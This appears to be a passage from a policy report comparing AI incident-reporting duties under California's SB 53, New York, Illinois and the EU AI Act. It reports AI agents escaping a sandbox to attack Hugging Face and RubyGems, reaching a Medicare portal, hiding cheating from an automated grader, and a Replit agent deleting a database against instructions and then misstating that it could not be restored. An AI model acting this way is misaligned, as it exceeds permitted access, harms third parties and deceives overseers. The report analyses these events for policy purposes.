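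The gap has a limited effect if few frontier developers are small, which seems likely given the cost of training at this scale. But revenue is a poor measure of resources, since a laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and still count as small because it sells almost nothing. The rule on affiliates closes part of the gap, because a subsidiary has to include its parent's revenue.

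Smaller developers face some pressure to comply. The act bars every frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a violation to the Attorney General. An employee could therefore expose a concealed incident, and the developer would risk embarrassment and closer scrutiny, though not a fine under the act.

Even for large developers, the maximum penalty is modest, at about 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for a developer just above the revenue threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. As a result, frontier developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million must report incidents but face no fine if they fail to.

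### What is left for deployers

A deployer can report to Cal OES as a member of the public. It can use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. Its annual report covers incidents it has reviewed, so a deployer's report that isn't reviewed won't be counted in the statistics.

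The form is also harder for a deployer to complete. Anyone who reports has to explain why the incident qualifies, which depends partly on whether the model's training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to state how much computing power was used. The hospital in the discharge-letter example may not know which model its product uses.

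A deployer may do better to contact the developer, whose transparency reports must each include a way to communicate with it. If the deployer's message makes the developer aware of a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to Cal OES within 15 days, and Cal OES must review the report. But the deployer has no duty to send the message, and the act doesn't expressly require the developer to investigate it.

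SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. This encouragement does not extend to companies whose models are all smaller, although they could use the public channel. The clause is also awkwardly drafted, because the definition of a critical safety incident refers throughout to frontier models. Taken literally, that definition excludes every incident involving a smaller model. Presumably the legislature meant incidents that would qualify if the model were larger.

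### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 Hochul signed the amendments, which adopted California's thresholds and four kinds of incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026. The table draws on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

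| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
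| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Reports on smaller models | Encouraged | No provision | Encouraged |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

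The change in the trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline. If a power company sends a developer detailed evidence that an agent has escaped its operators' control and injured an engineer, the New York and Illinois deadlines should start once the developer has learned those facts, even if it hasn't confirmed them. In California, the developer could argue that it had not discovered the incident until its own investigation ended.

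New York's new office can also make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that these rules may require more information after a critical safety incident. So the office could ask for the details that California's short form leaves out. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

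Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. In a comparison of the laws, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the audit as a check on whether developers followed the required processes, not on whether their models are safe. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so an auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it found. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could notice that a developer had promised to search its logs but didn't, which would partly address the problem of wilful blindness.

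Lawyers disagree about how far the three laws form one system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats New York's law as another separate state standard. For incident reporting, the first view seems more accurate, because a company that operates nationwide can follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere and send much the same short report to four offices.

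Each state can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that follows an approved federal rule wouldn't have to report to California, but would still have to send New York a copy of its federal report. Illinois can approve a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

### The case for binding developers alone

Supporters of SB 53 emphasize its small burden. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the duty applies to almost no start-ups in the state. If twenty frontier developers each spent $500,000 a year on reporting, the total would be $10 million, a sixth of what all 20,000 deployers would spend in the previous section's hypothetical example. The saving is less certain if the alternative is to add only the 2,000 largest deployers, which would cost $6 million in that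 example.

Having few duty-holders also suits an authority with few staff. Cal OES can realistically read every report from a handful of developers, but it could not promise the same for reports from hospitals, banks and schools, many of which would describe ordinary software faults. Short forms and narrow definitions further limit the number of reports, and Wiener emphasised in his statement to the committee that the act's incidents were "carefully defined".

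Another argument for developer-only reporting is expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 relies on frontier developers because they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. It says legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Reports from developers should give legislators better evidence for later laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argues that disclosure lays the groundwork for future policy.

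Expertise matters most when a model deceives its developer. The evidence might be a discrepancy between the model's reasoning and its actions, or a monitoring system that the model has quietly disabled. A deployer would rarely have access to either, so the developer can detect this kind of incident far more easily.

The focus on catastrophic risk gives supporters a further reason to leave deployers out. The sponsor of the Illinois law, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, presents it as a way to confront those risks while AI continues to bring benefits in medicine and science. The authorities will learn of an event that kills more than 50 people even if no deployer reports it. They may not know that an AI model was involved, and the developer might be able to tell them.

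Lobbying over the final bill is unlikely to be the reason SB 53 gives deployers no reporting duty. The bill's supporters included labour groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic, a frontier developer. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents after the last amendments, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the act. The committee's list of the main amendments supports this for the penalties and definitions, but it doesn't mention deployers.

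### What developers may miss

Loss of control shows the weakness of developer-only reporting most clearly. A developer's monitors may not detect that an agent running on a customer's equipment has ignored an order to stop and injured a worker. The customer will know at once, because its own staff gave the order. But SB 53 doesn't require the customer to tell anyone, and it may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as a claim from the worker or a wish to keep using the product.

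Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make the problem worse. When someone runs such a model on their own computers, the developer receives no logs. The developer still has to report critical safety incidents involving the model, but will usually learn of them only if a user tells it or the press covers them.

One reason the legislature gave for the act, in its findings, is that incident reporting systems make it possible to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. These are the effects that developers are least able to see.

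California also has no regular way to check that developers report the incidents they do see. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Requiring deployers to report would help even when they knew nothing the developer didn't. If a power company reported an incident and the developer didn't, Cal OES would have a reason to ask why.

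Critics also object to computing power as a measure of risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised tool would probably not be a foundation model under SB 53 because it lacks the required generality, and training it would take far fewer than 10^26 operations. Its developer would therefore have no duty to report even if someone used it to kill 100 people.

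A fixed threshold can also cover too many developers over time. The committee cites a projection that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2023. Developers well behind the frontier could by then cross 10^26 operations. The EU sets its main threshold for powerful general-purpose models at a tenth of California's figure, and METR notes that European officials can include models below it or exempt models above it.

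Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. A model's danger is harder to measure. The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of its threshold by finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but did not ask it to consider whether the law should bind deployers.

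### Reports received so far

California doesn't appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. There is none on the Cal OES page for the portal or in Leathley's account of an Assembly committee hearing on the outcomes of SB 53, held on 27 October 2026. Legislators at the hearing questioned executives and experts about cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual reports for the legislature and the governor that anonymise and combine the incidents.

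A low number of incidents in the first of these reports could mean that frontier models had caused little serious harm, that developers had failed to notice the harm, or that they had noticed it and not reported it. It could also result from the definition of a critical safety incident. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommends expanded incident reporting, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If nobody was injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, such an escape would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

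## Four incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who noticed them first

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in to the state. OpenAI's agents were also behind two less publicised incidents that year, at a software registry and on an Australian government website. In the fourth incident, in 2025, a coding agent sold by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. A law can miss incidents like these if it defines a reportable event too narrowly or binds the wrong parties.

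### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that it never intended to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released that month, also took part.

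| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, which it has already contained and reported to law enforcement |
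| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through its own security monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI, by contrast, had seen its agents misbehaving for weeks but had not realised that they had attacked another company, so on 17 July it asked Hugging Face about a break-in by its own agents.

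The two companies established the cause by comparing evidence. OpenAI's technical report says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. A reporting duty that began with discovery could hardly have started before that day. However, OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led to a quicker response.

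OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies.

### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems is a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. Its security team noticed on 12 May 2026 that somebody was flooding the registry with packages, and a team member announced "a major malicious attack" the same day. RubyGems stopped new registrations, removed more than 500 packages and reopened on 16 May.

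For another four months, no one explained publicly where the packages had come from. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced more than 2,000 packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and the activity resembled an earlier episode on a German-language wiki that OpenAI had acknowledged. Because the researchers had only the published packages to work from, they could see that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials, but not whether the attempts had succeeded.

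OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the registry, but described their tasks as harmless retrieval of public information and said it could not confirm the attempts to exploit security flaws. The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026) reports that RubyGems found no sign that anyone had obtained credentials and could not tell from its own evidence whether AI agents had made the packages.

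Kitts and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations if that is true. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look, or it found the attack and did not disclose it. A legal duty to report discovered incidents would address only the second possibility.

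OpenAI did not formally report the incident to the EU's AI Office either, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By then the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

### The Australian Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

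This time the victim doesn't appear to have noticed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the timeline. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed older activity and found the access in mid-August. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read it the next day, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government made the breach public that week.

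OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach. Nobody seems to have known about the breach for roughly the first 60 days, and OpenAI knew about it for the rest. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Wei and Heim see merit in phased reporting, which is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

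### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software on a customer's instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

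Lemkin noticed the loss himself. When he questioned the agent, it admitted acting without permission and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saw Lemkin's post on Friday 18 July and contacted him that morning. In a public reply, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced a stricter separation between development and live databases.

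Replit had built its agent on Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic was probably the model's developer. Masad didn't name the model in his reply, and blamed the incident on missing safeguards in Replit's product. Anthropic may have had a record of the agent's calls to Claude, but a command to delete a database is routine in software development. Only somebody who knew about Lemkin's instruction and knew that the database was live could have recognised this one as an incident.

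### The Hugging Face breach under US state law

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, concludes that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena find some uncertainty in each part of its definition.

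The incident qualifies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count. But they might equally have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The technical report of 26 August strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and had said so explicitly in their written reasoning. But the attempts it examined had not changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on, and it saw little sign that the models had tried to mislead human reviewers. A court would have to decide whether trying to fool an automated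 grader counts as subverting a developer's controls.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the law excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

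Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach with no injuries and little financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and its technical report describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape. After writing this, OpenAI could not easily argue that the incident revealed nothing new about catastrophic risk, but a general warning falls short of the demonstration that the definition requires.

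All of these conditions must hold at once. If a lawyer put their chances at 70%, 80% and 30% and treated them as independent, the chance of meeting all three would be about 17%. The model must also have been a frontier model. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but LawAI points out in its recommended amendments to SB 53 that it is not clear from public data whether training the model took more than 10^26 operations.

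California's officials also concluded, with less hesitation, that the breach did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI did not publish its findings about altered records until 16 days after the hearing. A spokesperson for the office added that the act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, but this incident was much closer to the act's purpose than an ordinary hack, because the developer had lost control of its own models.

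Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer may have to investigate whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous before it knows whether it must report. SB 53's exclusion for harm involving other software creates the same problem.

### The same breach under EU law

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, doubts that the Act's definition of a serious incident is broad enough to cover it. Of the harms in that definition, he considers only serious harm to property plausibly relevant to this case, and lawyers appear to take property to mean physical objects. On that reading, the definition doesn't cover a break-in that damages nothing physical.

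The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so Herbosch argues that they also cover cases where the model is the attacker. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules, so a developer that ignored its published interpretation would be taking a considerable risk.

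It is also uncertain whether the Act covered the models involved, because it essentially applies to models on the EU market and the research model was never for sale. Herbosch instead bases the case for coverage on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", and once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, a report that left out the research model would have omitted the main cause. Küsters disagrees, arguing in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the reporting duty to market access, which would mean the EU had no power to demand the report it received.

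Euractiv infers from the missing report on the RubyGems incident that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. Euractiv also says OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that it had. If OpenAI did report it, its interpretation can't be very narrow, and the missing RubyGems report needs another explanation. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office.

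Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office has since judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, in Anthropic's case about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

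### Gaps in the trigger and gaps in the choice of duty-holder

We can tell the two kinds of gap apart by asking whether the law would require a report if every company it binds knew everything about the incident. If not, its trigger is too narrow. If so, but those companies never learned of the incident and somebody else did, the gap lies in the choice of duty-holder.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who traced it to its source | Would adding deployers bind anyone new? |
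|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | No |
| RubyGems | RubyGems | Outside researchers, in public; OpenAI may have known earlier | No |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, two months later | OpenAI | No |
| Replit | The customer | The customer and Replit | Yes, the customer |

By this test, the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in what triggers California's reporting duty. OpenAI knew about the breach by 20 July but probably had no duty to tell the state. It had both built and deployed the agents, so a law that also covered deployers would have covered the same company twice. The same is true of the RubyGems and Medicare incidents, neither of which caused any known injury or large-scale damage.

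If SB 53 had covered any case in which a model breaks into an outside system, even when nobody is hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The wider trigger would have made more difference to the Medicare breach. That report would have been due 15 days after discovery in mid-August, around the end of the month and at least a week before the email to Services Australia. But it would have gone to Cal OES, which has no duty to warn a foreign government.

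A wider trigger would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, and perhaps not the RubyGems delay, because both delays came from a failure to detect incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another company's disclosure had prompted it to check its old records. Required checks of those records might have revealed the breach sooner.

Hugging Face and RubyGems could detect the attacks on them most easily, but neither a developer-only nor a deployer-inclusive law would normally bind them, because they had neither developed nor deployed the agents. Legislators could extend the reporting duty to victims, but both organisations announced the attacks promptly without being required to. They lacked a way to find out whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had an answer within a day of comparing evidence with OpenAI, while RubyGems waited four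 months for outside researchers to provide one. An authority that received reports from both victims and developers could look for matches between them, if developers knew enough about their own agents to report something.

Of the four incidents, only the Replit case shows a gap that comes from binding developers alone, and even there the first obstacle is the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 was not yet law, and it would not have covered a deleted database anyway. If a future law made the destruction of a customer's data reportable but bound only frontier developers, reporting a case like this would depend on Anthropic learning of a loss that only Lemkin and Replit could see.

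A law that covered deployers would bind Lemkin's company, which noticed the loss immediately, but the company is small and would probably fall below any sensible size threshold. Replit may be a better company to bind, because it serves many customers, has reason to read their complaints and can tell when the same fault affects several of them. Replit is the developer of a system, in the terms used for the discharge-letter example, so a law could cover it without covering deployers, by extending the reporting duty from companies that train models to companies that build products on them. Replit would still depend on customers to report what had gone wrong. Its chief executive replied within days to Lemkin, who had a large following on X, but a less prominent customer would have had to rely on the support desk.

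## Reporting by providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a deployer-inclusive reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and a developer-only duty for the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities, and the provider must then file a formal report. This duty would not have bound the customer whose public complaint alerted Replit to the deleted database, because a coding agent like Replit's would not normally be high-risk.

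### Serious incidents and high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, biometric identification and running power and water networks. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already regulates, including lifts, toys and medical devices.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

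- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is far wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident, since harm to one person can be enough. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the many undefined terms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds the threshold for "serious" vague compared with the OECD's work on AI incidents.

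The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, proposes some criteria for which harms must be reported. An injury would be serious if it puts someone in hospital. Damage to property would be serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For fundamental rights, the Commission would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, although the Act itself does not attach the word "serious" to this category. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action.

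Other EU laws already require incident reports in several industries, and many of these laws take precedence over the AI Act's reporting rules. The table follows the draft guidance, except for machinery, which the EU has since moved to a different product group.

| High-risk system | What the provider would report under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Recruitment software | All four kinds of harm |
| Lift or toy with an AI safety component | All four, perhaps in addition to a report under product law |
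| System that controls a power or water network | Infringements of fundamental rights only |
| Credit scoring by a bank | Infringements of fundamental rights only, if financial law covers the rest |
| Medical device | Infringements of fundamental rights only |
| Car, aircraft or industrial machine | Nothing, because product law governs these |

In the discharge-letter example, if the letter-writing software counts as a medical device, its provider has no duty under Article 73 to report the patient's bleeding, and any report would come under medical-device law. The hospital might still have to inform the provider, because that duty is in a different article without the same limit. If the software doesn't count as a medical device, it is probably not high-risk, because drafting letters is not among the uses in Annex III.

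The row on power and water networks depends on a doubtful reading of the Act. Article 73(9) narrows the reporting duty for providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules. The Commission's draft applies this narrower duty to infrastructure systems in general, reasoning that two EU directives already require infrastructure companies to report disruptions within 24 hours. But those directives bind the utility, which is usually the deployer. The company that sold the control software may have no duty under them, and the draft would also excuse it from reporting its system's part in a blackout under the AI Act. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers that some of the disruptions utilities report are serious incidents under the AI Act, and it has promised to explain later how the regimes fit together.

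### From the deployer to the authority

Suppose a haulage company with 60 employees buys recruitment software from a ten-person firm. A manager looks through the rejected applications and finds that, since the last update, the software has turned down every applicant who mentioned maternity leave. The haulage company is the deployer and the software firm is the provider.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules). Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

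The provider must then report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires the report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The maximum is normally 15 days, but it falls to 10 if somebody has died, and to two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the recruitment software had rejected mothers in three countries at once, its provider might have had two days to report instead of 15.

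A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples of such alterations.

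If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with whatever changes are necessary. The Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The Commission left blank the rest of its list of circumstances in which a provider counts as unreachable.

| Day | What happens in the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| 0 | The haulage company identifies the incident |
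| 1 | The draft's 24 hours for informing the provider run out |
| 2 | If the provider has not answered, the company takes over its duties |
| 15 | Last day for the formal report |
| 22 | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures, if it received the report on day 15 |

The 2026 amendments change who receives some reports. A provider generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the same company or corporate group develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The deadlines do not change, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes.

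Independent deployers of these systems remain under national supervision. If a large AI company had made the recruitment software, the AI Office would receive that company's report and a national authority would receive the haulage company's. The AI Office must forward the provider's report to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the applicants were rejected. Someone would still have to recognise that the two reports concerned the same incident.

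### Whose awareness starts the clock

The 15-day reporting period starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident". The words "where applicable" allow two readings, which produce different deadlines.

On one reading of the Act, the provider's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the deployer waited ten days to tell the provider, the provider would have five days left to report. On the other reading, the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has taken over the reporting duty because it can't reach the provider. In the same example, the provider would have the full 15 days, and the authority might receive the formal report 25 days after the deployer discovered the incident.

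The second reading is probably right, because it gives "where applicable" a natural meaning and doesn't put a provider in breach of a deadline that expired before it knew of the incident. The Commission's draft also mentions only the provider's awareness when it explains the provider's deadlines, although a passage on infrastructure refers to "the provider/deployer".

Even so, the second reading is hard on deployers when the limit is two days. A deployer that took the full 24 hours to contact the provider, then waited another 24 hours for an answer, would become responsible for reporting just as the deadline expired. To report on time, it would have to prepare the report while it waited.

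### What applies in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice inviting comments on the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the expected start of reporting under Article 73. Nine days before the starting date, the EU published the "digital omnibus" on AI, which amends the Act. This law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislature's two main reasons were that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would apply them.

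The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so the deployer's duty in Article 26, which is in Section 3, does not apply yet. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the provider's duty in Article 73, and the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision without its own date. On a literal reading, the provider's duty began in August 2026, and the deployer's matching duty will follow 16 or 24 months later. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert takes this literal view for products such as lifts in *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*.

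However, the literal reading is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply yet. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle, because it applies the Act to a high-risk system marketed before the postponed rules begin only if the system's design changes significantly after they begin. Every recruitment tool on sale in December 2026 will have reached the market before those rules begin in December 2027, so an authority that demanded an Article 73 report about one would have to explain why the Act covered its provider.

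The omnibus also requires the Commission to write equivalent rules for AI in machinery, including incident reporting, and to have them apply by 2 August 2028, in line with the other high-risk rules. This suggests that the legislature expected incident reporting to begin at the same time as the other high-risk rules. On balance, providers probably have no enforceable duty under Article 73 yet, though a cautious provider might report a serious incident anyway.

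If the literal reading is correct, the EU has a developer-only law for high-risk systems until the end of 2027. Providers must report the incidents they learn about, but the employers, banks and public bodies that use their systems do not have to tell providers anything. In the hypothetical example with 200 incidents a year, providers would report 50, and the authorities would not learn of the 90 that only deployers noticed, or 120 over the 16 months. If Article 73 does not yet bind anyone, the authorities might not receive the providers' reports either.

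Article 111(2) will keep limiting coverage after the rules take effect. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, neither the firm nor its customers will have duties as operators of a high-risk system. The legislature explained that this exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Private employers could keep using an exempt tool for longer, but few software products stay unchanged for years, and lawyers will no doubt argue about which updates are significant.

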